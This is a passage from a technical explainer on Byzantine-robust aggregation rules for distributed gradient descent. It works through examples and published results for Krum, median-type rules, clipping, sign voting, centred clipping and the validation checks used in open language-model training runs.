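2. For each vector, it keeps only the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others.
3. It adds these up to get the vector's score.
4. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. If there is a tie, the worker with the lowest number wins.

Suppose the delivery firm now has seven workers, two of them Byzantine, so each score covers three neighbours. The five honest workers send the same gradients as in the first example. Worker 6 sends −1,000, and worker 7 sends −158.1, the mean of all seven numbers.

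| Worker | Sends | Squared distances to all others | Krum score (three nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1,054,000 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1,046,000 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 1,050,000 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 1,043,000 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 1,051,000 | 7.0 |
| 6 | −1,000 | 5,812,000 | 2,743,000 |
| 7 | −158.1 | 851,000 | 84,000 |

A server that picked the vector with the smallest total distance to the others would choose worker 7, and the firm's quote would rise from 40 minutes to 119. Worker 6 makes this possible by adding a large distance to every honest worker's total. Krum ignores worker 6 when it scores the honest workers, because worker 6's value of −1,000 is not among their three nearest neighbours. It picks 10.8, and the quote falls to 34.6 minutes.

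Krum can still pick a Byzantine vector, but only one that lies near honest vectors. Each vector's score leaves out the f + 1 vectors furthest from it. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest vector's counted neighbours, even the Byzantine ones, are therefore no further from it than this omitted honest vector is. This means that distances between honest vectors limit its score. To be picked, a Byzantine vector must score at least as low, and some of its counted neighbours are honest, so it must lie close to them.

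The argument holds only if every score includes at least one honest neighbour, so Krum requires 2f + 2 < n. With five workers and two attackers, each score would cover only one neighbour. If both attackers sent −1,000, their scores would be zero and Krum would select that value. With seven workers, each attacker's score would also include two honest neighbours about a thousand away, raising it to around two million.

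The rule takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.

### Multi-Krum and the median-type rules

Krum uses one worker's gradient and discards the rest. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and plain averaging when m = n. In the 2017 experiments, Blanchard and colleagues set m to n − f.

Xie and colleagues proposed three rules based on medians:

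- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors. It need not be one of them.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value separately for each parameter. If n is even, it takes the mean of the two middle values.
- The mean around the median starts from the middle value for each parameter and averages the n − f values nearest to it.

In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues added two more rules that treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. The Phocas rule averages the n − b values nearest to the trimmed mean.

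The next table applies these rules to the seven numbers above, with b = 2 and m = 5. The honest workers' mean is 10.3.

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Averaging | −158.1 |
| Krum | 10.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 10.3 |
| Geometric median | 9.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 9.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.2 |
| Mean around the median | 10.3 |
| Phocas | 10.3 |

Every rule except averaging gives a usable answer. But the medians and the trimmed mean are more than 1 below the honest mean, because both false numbers lie at the same end of the range. This shift only shortens the step here, but a shift of the same size can reverse the step when the true gradient is smaller.

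### The 2018 comparison

Xie and colleagues tested their three rules against averaging, Krum, Multi-Krum and the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. They used 20 workers and two image-recognition tasks.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Network | Two hidden layers | Five convolutional and two fully connected layers |
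| Mini-batch | 32 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Rounds | 500 | 4,000 |
| Correct if the right class is | The top guess | Among the top three guesses |

They ran each experiment ten times, using the same random seeds for every rule, and averaged the results. In both attacks, six of the 20 vectors were false. The Gaussian attack used σ = 200, and the omniscient attack used a multiplier of −10²⁰.

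Without an attack, the rules differed very little. Multi-Krum, the geometric median and the mean around the median matched averaging. The coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum and the medoid were the slowest.

The experiments in *Phocas* used the same two tasks, number of workers and attacks, so the table combines results from both papers. It is based on their written descriptions of the MNIST accuracy curves. Both papers report similar results on CIFAR-10.

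| Rule | Gaussian attack | Omniscient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Failed | Failed |
| Medoid | Worked, slowly | Failed |
| Krum | Worked, slowly | Worked, more slowly |
| Multi-Krum | Slightly slower | Slightly worse |
| Geometric median | As without an attack | Bad solution |
| Coordinate-wise median | Slightly slower | Bad solution |
| Mean around the median | As without an attack | As without an attack |
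| Trimmed mean | Slightly slower | Bad solution |
| Phocas | As without an attack | As without an attack |

Under the Gaussian attack, only averaging failed. Under the omniscient attack, both medians ended at bad solutions, even though Xie and colleagues had proved them resilient. Krum was slow but reached the same accuracy as the best rules.

The ranking changed again when errors were scattered across all the workers. Xie and colleagues flipped four bits in one of the 20 numbers received for each of the first 1,000 parameters, so every worker's vector was partly false. Krum and Multi-Krum got stuck at bad solutions whatever the assumed value of f. The coordinate-wise median and the mean around the median still worked well. They were also the only rules that worked when one of 20 servers received numbers multiplied at random by −10²⁰. Of the rules in the first paper, only the mean around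 the median did well in all of these tests.

### Why the medians failed

When most workers are honest, the median of all submitted values lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Xie and colleagues based their proof on this fact, but the median can still have the opposite sign from the honest mean. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for a parameter and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean and median are both 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The server therefore moves the parameter the wrong way, even though an honest worker sent the value it used.

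The size of the false values makes no difference here, because they lower the median by occupying the lowest ranks. With 20 workers, the median is the mean of the 10th and 11th smallest values. If six false values lie at the bottom, these are the 4th and 5th smallest of the 14 honest values. For normally distributed noise, they lie on average 0.56 s below the honest mean.

A shift of about half the standard deviation of the honest workers' gradients reverses the update for any parameter whose gradient is smaller than the shift, but is harmless when the gradient is large. The table gives the expected median for one parameter, in units of s. The two versions of the attack give different medians because the 2018 attackers reverse the honest workers' sum, which has the wrong sign in some rounds.

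| True gradient | Expected median, 2017 version | Expected median, 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.55 | −0.007 |
| 0.1 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Most parameters of a large network are probably near the top of this table. With a million parameters, a true gradient of length 10 and s = 1, a typical entry of the gradient is 0.01. Under the 2018 attack, the median would then point away from the gradient on average, and an attacker who knew the true gradient could do far more damage.

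This also explains why the median reaches a bad solution instead of diverging. Training progresses while gradients are large compared with the noise. As the gradients shrink, the shift becomes as large as they are, and each parameter stalls where its gradient is about half of s. For a delivery firm with 20 workers and s = 2, the quote would settle about 1.1 minutes away from 30. That error is small, but a neural network would have a similar error in every parameter at once.

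Xie and colleagues instead write in their discussion that the omniscient attack slows convergence by increasing the median's variance. Extra variance alone would be less likely to lead to a bad solution, because random errors partly cancel over many rounds, while the shift keeps pushing the model toward higher loss.

The other results are consistent with the same explanation. The trimmed mean with b = 6 drops the six false values and also the six largest honest ones, leaving an average that is about 0.65 s too low. The mean around the median keeps the 14 values nearest the median, which are the honest ones, so their average has no shift. Under the Gaussian attack, each false value is equally likely to fall on either side, so all six fall on the same side for only about 3% of parameters, and that side is random.

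The geometric median fails for a related reason. It is the point where the pulls of all the received vectors cancel, with each vector pulling equally hard regardless of its distance. The six omniscient vectors all pull in the same direction, so the 14 honest ones can balance them only if the point moves towards the omniscient vectors. When the honest vectors are all about equally far from their mean, the point moves by about 0.46 · √d · s. Late in training, the honest mean is only about 0.27 · √d · s long and consists mostly of noise. The geometric median therefore moves past zero, to about −0.7 times the honest mean. Six Gaussian vectors pull in unrelated directions, so their pulls largely cancel.

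Number overflow is another possible cause. A computer normally finds a distance by first computing its square. For a vector of length 10²⁰, the square is about 10⁴⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The medoid's failure may be a sign of overflow. Each false vector is very far from 14 others, while each honest vector is very far from only six, so with exact arithmetic the medoid should have been honest. If every vector's total distance had overflowed to infinity, the choice would have depended on how the program broke ties. Xie and colleagues do not mention overflow, and repeating the experiment with a multiplier of −1,000 would show whether it was the cause.

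### When the guarantees apply

Krum's proof has a second requirement besides the limit on f. The honest noise must be small compared with the gradient:

η · √d · s < ‖g‖,

where

η² = 2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

For 20 workers and six attackers, η² is 208 and η is about 14.4, so the typical distance between an honest vector and g, √d · s, must be less than about a fourteenth of the gradient's length.

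Even the delivery firm can't satisfy this for long. With five workers and one attacker, η is 4.2. At s = 2, the guarantee holds only while the gradient exceeds 8.5, so it ends once the quote has improved by a minute and a half, to 38.5. To keep the guarantee until the quote is within half a minute of 30, each worker would need mini-batches of about 4,600 deliveries instead of 16.

A large network is much further from meeting the requirement. With a million parameters, s = 1 and a gradient of length 10, √d · s is 1,000, but it should be below 0.7. Increasing the mini-batch size reduces s only by the square root of the increase, so mini-batches would have to be about two million times larger to meet the requirement.

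The requirement must fail near a minimum, because g approaches zero and the noise usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this in the patent application. They interpret their convergence theorem as showing that the parameters reach an "almost flat" region, where the length of the gradient is at most η · √d · s. In the example with a million parameters, that region includes every point where the gradient is shorter than 14,400, so the theorem would not guarantee any further progress for a model whose gradient has length 10.

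The rules of Xie and colleagues have the same kind of requirement with different factors. For 20 workers and six attackers they are as follows:

| Rule | η | Result under the omniscient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14.4 | Worked |
| Geometric median | 13.1 | Bad solution |
| Mean around the median | 11.8 | Worked |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.7 | Bad solution |

The coordinate-wise median failed even though its requirement is by far the easiest to meet, while Krum worked with the hardest. These factors limit how far a rule's output can be from g in the worst case, but they don't show whether the errors from a particular attack cancel over time. Under the omniscient attack, Krum picks one honest vector, which is about √d · s away from g but in a new random direction each round. The median is roughly half as far from g, so its error counts as smaller in a proof based only on distance, but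 that error has a component opposite to the gradient in every round.

### The cost of robust rules

The paper by Blanchard and colleagues received three reviews from the 2017 conference. One reviewer praised it for applying an established idea about faults to machine learning. Another voted against it to the end, arguing that few users would accept a slower and less accurate model to guard against attacks that might never happen.

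The objection about speed is correct for Krum, because its output carries the noise of a single worker. Each worker would need a mini-batch 20 times larger to match an average over 20 honest workers. Blanchard and colleagues argued that a modest increase was enough in practice, since Krum with mini-batches of 20 had caught up by round 500. Mini-batches of 20 still take almost seven times as much computation per round as the mini-batches of three in their Gaussian experiment.

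Multi-Krum works better. When it averages 14 of 20 vectors, it needs mini-batches only about 1.4 times larger to match plain averaging. In the spam-filtering experiment, Multi-Krum with 33% Byzantine workers learned as fast as averaging with none. With no Byzantine workers, the two methods were also about equally fast.

One reviewer pointed out that setting m to n − f assumes that the server knows the number of attackers, and asked for results with other values. If the server in the seven-worker example used f = 1 instead of 2, Multi-Krum would average six vectors, including worker 7's. The result would be −17.8, and the quote would rise to about 49 minutes. Krum would still pick an honest worker's vector. Overestimating f is safer but discards vectors from honest workers. The geometric and coordinate-wise medians need no estimate of f, an advantage that Xie and colleagues stress.

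Two reviewers complained that the datasets were small enough for one computer, so the experiments only simulated distributed training on tasks that did not need it. One suggested a deep network on CIFAR-10, and Xie and colleagues used that dataset the following year. But CIFAR-10 has fewer training images than MNIST, so their tests did not answer the objection about scale. The other reviewer doubted that many applications needed more data than one workstation could handle. That doubt is harder to justify now that language models train on trillions of words.

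The rules also differ in how much work the server does. Krum compares every pair of vectors, which means 190 comparisons for 20 workers and about 54,000 for 330. The median-type rules take time roughly proportional to n · d, as averaging does. If several servers each hold part of the model, each can run the coordinate-wise rules separately, but Krum and the geometric median require the servers to exchange information about distances.

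### Proofs for Multi-Krum

Practitioners adopted Multi-Krum more readily than Krum, although the 2017 paper contained no proof about it. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report published in 2019 with the AggregaThor training system, extended the original argument to Multi-Krum. If Krum's conditions hold and m is at most n − f − 2, the chosen vectors lie on average within a cone around the gradient. An average of vectors in a cone stays in the cone, so Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient too. The report also estimates that, when nobody attacks, Multi-Krum's speed relative to averaging is on the order of √(m/n), which is 0.77 for 12 vectors out of 20 and 0.22 for Krum (m = 1).

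Bareilles and colleagues call their 2026 result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first under their stricter definition, which bounds the output's squared distance from the honest mean by a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' variance and does not assume small noise. The proof also covers m = n − f, the setting used in 2017 and just outside the range of the 2019 proof. Their version of the score counts one more neighbour than the original and needs only n > 2f.

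They call the smallest multiple that works for a rule its robustness coefficient, written ρ here. Their formulas give these ranges for 20 workers:

| Rule | ρ with one attacker | ρ with six attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | At least 0.06 | At least 0.75 |
| Krum | 0.9 to 6.2 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.2 to 1.9 | 3.0 to 7.8 |

Multi-Krum has the better guarantee in both columns, especially when there are few attackers. The ranges overlap, so its true coefficient may not be lower. Bareilles and colleagues also show that several earlier bounds, which researchers had believed exact, were too loose.

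### Robust aggregation as an inexact gradient

A robust rule gives the server an approximation of the honest mean. Optimisation theorists had long studied gradient descent with approximation errors, for reasons unrelated to attackers. Gaucher and colleagues showed that the Byzantine problem fits into that theory, so the theory's results apply to any rule with a known ρ.

They considered workers that compute exact gradients on different data. The spread of the honest gradients around their mean has a fixed part, G², and a part that grows with the gradient, B²‖g‖². The squared error of the server's vector is then at most

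ρG² + ρB²‖g‖².

If ρB² is less than 1, the part of the error that grows with the gradient only slows training. The fixed part leaves a permanent error. For a bowl-shaped loss, the final loss exceeds its minimum by at most an amount proportional to ρG²/(1 − ρB²).

Suppose each of the delivery firm's 20 workers holds the records of a different depot, six workers are Byzantine, and the honest depots' average times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With Multi-Krum, ρ is at most 7.8, so the server's gradient is off by at most 5.6 and the quote could settle up to 5.6 minutes from the honest average. A lower bound cited by Gaucher and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee an error below about 0.9 minutes in this setting. A better rule could reduce the error but not eliminate it, because the server can't distinguish a lying worker from an honest one at an unusual depot.

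Gaucher and colleagues found it surprising that such a simple description loses almost nothing. For the best rules, the guaranteed error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, even though the server never uses the workers' identities across rounds. With random mini-batches, identities become useful because the server can follow each worker over time and average out that worker's noise.

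Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) analysed this case in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. If all workers sample the same data and send only their latest gradient, the guarantee stops improving once the squared gradient falls to the order of ρ · d · s². They proved that this error is unavoidable in the worst case, so the difficulty near a minimum is not only due to a weakness in Krum's original proof.

They analyse a remedy called local momentum, in which each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients. The error caused by noise then shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the error caused by differences in data remains. If the running average gives 10% weight to each new gradient and the true gradient changes slowly, the noise falls to about 23% of s. Six omniscient attackers out of 20 would then shift the coordinate-wise median by about 0.13 s instead of 0.56 s, and training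 could get much closer to the minimum before the updates reversed.

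## Whether limiting the size of updates is enough

Both attacks seem to rely on sending long vectors, since the Gaussian attack needs a large σ and the omniscient attack needs a κ above (n − f)/f. An obvious defence is clipping, which shortens any vector longer than some maximum C. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater et al., 2026) lists limits on updates as one of three classes of defence, alongside excluding corrupted updates and replacing the mean with a robust statistic. Clipping takes little computation, but its effect depends on whether the server clips before or after it averages.

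### Clipping after averaging

Engineers who train large models commonly clip the averaged gradient so that one unusual batch cannot cause a huge step. If the average is longer than a limit C, the server scales it down to length C without changing its direction.

Limiting the size of updates slows the omniscient attack but does not stop it. In the delivery example with κ = 100, the average is −191.96, and a server that clips at 5 uses −5 instead. The quote then rises by 2.5 minutes each round, rather than by 96 in the first, and reaches 65 minutes after ten rounds and 290 after a hundred. The slower rise gives the firm more time to notice the attack.

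Under the Gaussian attack, clipping the average nearly stops training. With a million parameters, six Gaussian workers out of 20 and σ = 200, the average has a length of about 24,500, but its component along g is only 7. After clipping to length 1, each step moves 0.0003 in the right direction and almost 1 in a random one. The random movements partly cancel over time while the useful ones add up, but even if g never changed, the total useful movement would take about 12 million rounds to match the total random movement.

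### Clipping each worker's vector

If the server clips every vector to length at most C before averaging, the f false vectors add at most fC/n to the average, however large κ or σ is. With six Byzantine workers out of 20, that is 0.3C. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use this argument to motivate their rule. If no honest vector is longer than C, clipping changes only the false ones.

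Suppose the delivery firm clips each worker's gradient at 5. When the guess is 40 minutes, the four honest workers count as 5 each and worker 5 as −5, so the average is 3 and the quote improves. As the quote nears 30 minutes, the honest gradients shrink, but worker 5 can keep sending −5. The honest gradients and worker 5's cancel out when the true gradient is 1.25, so the quote settles about 1.25 minutes too high. More generally, if C is large enough that the honest vectors aren't clipped, progress can stop once the gradient's length falls to fC/(n − f).

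Large models are harder to protect because their honest vectors consist mostly of noise. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well their directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If the noise is about ten times as long as the true gradient g, each honest vector has a cosine of about 0.1 with g. After clipping to length C, such a vector contributes only about 0.1C along g, while an accurate reversed gradient contributes −C.

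Two coordinated attackers out of 20 can therefore reverse the average, because the 18 honest workers contribute 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 in units of C and the attackers contribute −2. Without clipping, two attackers need κ above 9. A false vector with κ = 9.5 is still shorter than an honest one, which is ten times as long as g, so a limit that lets honest vectors through would let this attack through too.

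With a million parameters, s = 1 and a gradient of length 10, the cosine is 0.01, so one attacker could outweigh 99 honest workers.

Clipping works much better against the Gaussian attack. In a model with a million parameters, a random vector of length C typically has a component of about 0.001C along g, positive or negative. Six such vectors together contribute about 0.002C, compared with 1.4C from 14 honest workers whose updates have a cosine of 0.1 with g. They also add less noise than the honest workers do, so the main effect of the attack is the loss of six workers' useful updates.

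Clipping also makes the attacker's knowledge more useful. Against plain averaging, an attacker can make up for a poor estimate of g by scaling it up. When the server limits the length of updates, the error in the estimate takes up part of the permitted length. The table assumes 20 workers, an honest cosine of 0.1, and a C no longer than the honest vectors.

| What the attackers reverse | Cosine of their estimate with g | Attackers needed to reverse the average |
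|---|---|---|
| The true gradient (2017 version) | 1 | 2 |
| The honest workers' mean (2018 version) | About 0.4 | 5 |
| Their own mini-batch gradients | 0.1 | 11 |
| Nothing: they send random vectors | About 0 | No number is enough |

### Voting on signs

A stricter limit applies to each parameter separately. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) has workers send only the sign of each gradient entry, and the server moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction most workers voted for, so the values of κ and σ no longer matter. A Gaussian worker votes at random, and an omniscient worker always votes against the true sign.

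The arithmetic is similar to that for clipping. If a parameter's true gradient is a tenth of the honest noise s, and the noise is normally distributed, an honest worker votes for the correct sign about 54% of the time. Each honest vote therefore adds 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 to the correct sign's lead on average. Eighteen honest workers give it an average lead of about 1.4 votes, which two attackers who know the true sign can overturn.

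The convergence proof of Bernstein and colleagues covers weaker attackers, which they call "blind". A blind attacker may multiply the entries of its own gradient by any numbers, but must choose them before seeing the gradient. If it reverses its own noisy gradient, its vote is worth −0.08, so honest workers keep their lead as long as they are the majority. With f attackers among n workers, the noise term in the proof grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f/n), which is 2.5 for six attackers out of 20 and 10 for nine. The proof does not cover the 2017 omniscient attack, in which the attackers know g from the whole dataset.

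The experiments also used blind attackers. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs using seven machines. The network still learned when three machines reversed their signs, although training was slightly unstable until they lowered the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, they compared voting with Multi-Krum set to tolerate two attackers, the most its proof allows with seven workers. Some attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, and others multiplied them by 10 and then randomised the signs. Multi-Krum failed badly once there were more than two attackers, while voting got worse gradually.

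Voting also has a drawback when every worker is honest. It ignores the size of gradients, so a few large ones cannot outweigh many small ones. Bernstein and colleagues describe a gradient entry that is 50 in a tenth of batches and −1 in the rest. Its mean is 4.1, but nine out of ten votes are negative, so the majority has the wrong sign. The noise they measured in an image network was close to symmetric, which makes such errors less likely. On ImageNet, voting cut training time by about 25% because workers sent much less data, but final accuracy was slightly lower.

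### Centred clipping

Clipping around zero shortens honest vectors even when they all agree. Karimireddy and colleagues instead clip each vector's distance from a reference point v, normally the server's output from the previous round:

F = v + (1/n) · Σ (v_i − v) · min(1, C/‖v_i − v‖).

Suppose the delivery firm's previous output, which serves as the reference point, was 10.5 and C is 3. Workers 1 to 4 send 12.5, 9.0, 10.8 and 7.9. These are all within 3 of the reference point, so clipping leaves them unchanged. Worker 5 sends −1,000, which is clipped to 7.5. The mean of the five values is then 9.54, close to the honest workers' mean of 10.05. Ordinary clipping at 3 would have given 1.8.

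Centring does not solve the problem of noisy vectors. If the noise is ten times as long as g, two omniscient attackers out of 20 can still move the output by slightly more than the length of g. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore combine centred clipping with local momentum, which makes the honest vectors less noisy. In the earlier example, where each new gradient has a weight of 10%, momentum would raise an honest vector's cosine with g from 0.1 to about 0.4. Reversing the average under ordinary clipping would then take six omniscient attackers out of 20 instead of two.

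Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers. It bounds the squared error by 4,000 · f/n times the typical squared distance between honest vectors, plus a term that shrinks if the server repeats the clipping step. This bound is far too loose to guide practice, and they acknowledge that they did not try to improve the constants.

In their experiments, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five were Byzantine in three of the attacks and 11 in the fourth. Centred clipping did best in almost every test. In a separate comparison without momentum, its accuracy changed little as the clipping limit C varied from 0.1 to 1,000. A limit of 1,000 probably clipped almost no vectors, so the attacks evidently did not depend on very long ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well clipping handles an omniscient attack with a huge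 κ.

Centred clipping has another advantage over Krum and the medians, which tend to ignore unusual honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 honest workers on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Krum and both medians stayed at about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits. Centred clipping avoided this problem because it shortens unusual vectors instead of ignoring them.

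### Adding spot checks

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combined centred clipping with checks that remove attackers. Their system has no central server and requires every worker to have access to all the training data. A round works roughly as follows:

1. Each worker computes a gradient from data chosen by a public random seed, and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result.
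2. The workers combine their gradients by centred clipping, each handling one part of the vector.
3. A shared random draw picks one or more validators and a worker for each to check.
4. The validator recomputes that worker's gradient and reports any mismatch.
5. If there is a report, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two workers lied.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested clipping on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. In one attack, they sent their own gradients, reversed and multiplied by 1,000. In another, they all sent vectors in the same random direction, also scaled up by 1,000. The researchers deliberately did not filter out these vectors by size, so that clipping would have to limit their effect.

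Clipping alone would be unreliable with seven attackers among sixteen workers. If the attackers sent accurate reversed gradients, the nine honest workers would outweigh them under ordinary clipping only if the cosine between the honest gradients and the true gradient exceeded 7/9, or about 0.78. Centred clipping without bans failed under most of the attacks, as did both medians. Training recovered from all but one of the attacks with one validator per step and strong clipping, which shortened about half of the honest vectors. The exception was an attack that stays within the honest workers' noise, and recovering from it required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Weak clipping, which affected almost no honest vectors, was most sensitive to the enlarged attacks.

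The system usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. If one randomly chosen validator checks one randomly chosen target at each step, and Byzantine validators never report anyone, catching all seven takes about 37 steps on average. Clipping limits the damage attackers can do at each step until they are banned. With no attack, strong clipping reduced final accuracy by only 0.6%.

The same researchers trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. Some attacks raised the loss significantly, but the model recovered much faster than it could have been retrained to the same point from scratch. Strong clipping sped up recovery. Hospitals could not use this method without sharing their patients' records, because validators must be able to repeat any worker's calculation.

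### Optimisers that normalise the update

Many modern optimisers already control the size of each step. Normalised gradient descent gives every update the same length, and AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a layer's update as a matrix and keeps its directions but makes them about equally strong, whatever the size of the gradient.

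Such optimisers act on the combined vector, so they have the same weakness as clipping after averaging. An average of −0.2g and one of −200g both produce a full-sized step uphill. Normalising helps when the average points the right way but is too short. For example, nine plain sign-flippers out of 20 reduce the average to 0.1g, and the optimiser restores the step to full size but also enlarges the noise. Normalising does not change the reversal threshold, which stays at (n − f)/f.

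Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, tested both sides of this threshold. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers whose data differed strongly. Five workers were Byzantine, so the threshold was 4. Before applying each rule, the server averaged the vectors in random pairs. The table shows Muon's accuracy, in percent, when the attackers sent the honest mean multiplied by −κ.

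| Aggregation rule | No attack | κ = 1 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 89.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| Geometric median | 88.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 |
| Centred clipping | 76.3 | 69.6 | 81.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3 | 28.0 | 60.3 |
| Krum | 54.9 | 25.8 | 22.7 |

Averaging did best because both attacks were too weak to reverse the average's direction. The average was still 0.6 times the honest mean at κ = 1 and 0.78 times at κ = 0.1. This difference in size doesn't affect Muon, but even ordinary gradient descent fell only from 40.6% to 39.3% at κ = 1. The unattacked runs divided the data among 25 honest workers instead of 20, which may explain why centred clipping scored higher in one attacked run than it did without an attack.

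A stronger attack reversed the ranking, and the geometric median did better than averaging. In each round, the attackers tested four kinds of false vector, including a reversed mean with κ = 5, and sent the one that did the most damage to the geometric median. Muon's normalisation did not protect averaging, and accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing. With the geometric median, Muon's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, even though the attackers had chosen their vectors to defeat that rule.

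Normalisation did help when a robust rule had already prevented a reversal. Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter language model on simple stories, using the geometric median with seven honest and two Byzantine workers. At κ = 5, a plain average would have been about −0.33 times the honest mean. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Optimiser | No attack | κ = 5 |
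|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.876 |

Only ordinary gradient descent suffered much, probably because the geometric median produced a vector that pointed the right way but was too short, and the other three optimisers corrected its length.

In another test, Muon had only a small advantage over a simpler method that normalises each block of parameters. Both methods continued from the same trained image classifier under the geometric median. At κ = 5, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 85.0% with Muon and from 90.8% to 82.4% with the simpler method. Muon's large lead in the other tests therefore came more from faster training than from resistance to attack.

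### What open training networks do

Open networks have adopted limits on the size of each participant's update, but they do not rely on those limits alone. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters and let anyone join. The system scales every contribution to the same length, averages the 15 from the highest-scoring participants, and then keeps only the sign of each entry. According to the paper, taking signs limits the final update, but without the scaling one participant could still dominate it by sending a larger vector.

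To test the direction of contributions, a validator applies those of five participants to the model one at a time in each round, and scores each by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample of data. A reversed gradient raises the loss, so its sender falls in the ranking and soon loses its place in the average. But the validator cannot test everyone in every round, so a participant with a good record could send one enormous vector before its score fell. Equal scaling limits the damage from that round. The researchers found that in practice it greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine participants, and that it did not slow training in simulations without attackers.

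In the later *Covenant-72B* run, Lidin and colleagues scaled contributions relative to their median length, which a minority of attackers cannot push outside the range of honest lengths. The run kept the loss test and the earlier run's check against copying, in which each participant receives its own share of the data. A participant gets a negative score if its update improves the loss more on other data than on its own. Two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. The open runs pay participants only for the updates they send, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

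Other networks need different checks because their participants do different work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system in which participants pass intermediate results to one another, so one false result can spoil the work of many. Validators record which participants handled each piece of data and the resulting loss, then look for participants associated with unusual losses. Malicious participants stood out clearly in an early experiment. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes checks on the computation and sampling of untrusted machines that run the model for reinforcement learning.

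Checking an update's direction may take less computation than measuring the loss. *PoCQ* (2026) proposes that validators compare each update, by length and cosine, with a reference built from other updates they hold. Each comparison takes time proportional to d, which is a fraction of the time one training step takes.

Such a check could detect an accurate reversed gradient even in very noisy data. Suppose honest vectors have a cosine of 0.1 with g and the validator's reference is the mean of five of them. Another honest vector would have a cosine of about 0.02 with the reference, and an exact reversed gradient about −0.22. With a million parameters, chance changes these values by only about 0.001, so the validator could easily tell them apart. To pass, an attacker would have to send a vector partly aligned with the honest ones.

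## Smaller attacks that pass the checks

A server can catch both standard attacks by measuring the length of each vector. For a model with a million parameters, honest noise s = 1 and a true gradient of length 10, every honest vector has a length within a few units of 1,000. A Gaussian attacker with σ = 200 sends vectors about 200,000 long. The 2018 version of the omniscient attack multiplies the honest sum by −10²⁰, which produces vectors about 4 × 10²³ long. If the server drops every vector longer than twice the median length, it removes all the false vectors and keeps all the honest ones.

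### What passing such a test shows

A length check followed by plain averaging is a weak defence. It would withstand both attacks at these sizes, but an omniscient attacker can pass the check by lowering κ to 100, which makes its vector exactly as long as an honest one. With one such worker among 20, the average becomes −4.05g. The Gaussian attacker cannot adapt this way, because it would have to keep σ below about 2, and random vectors of that size add little to the honest noise.

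Withstanding the Gaussian attack with σ = 200 therefore shows only that a rule can ignore vectors that a very simple filter would remove. Withstanding the omniscient attack with κ = 10²⁰ is slightly better evidence, since that attack defeated both medians in the 2018 comparison. Neither result shows whether a rule withstands false vectors of ordinary length, which three papers from 2018 and 2019 studied.

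### A large change to one parameter

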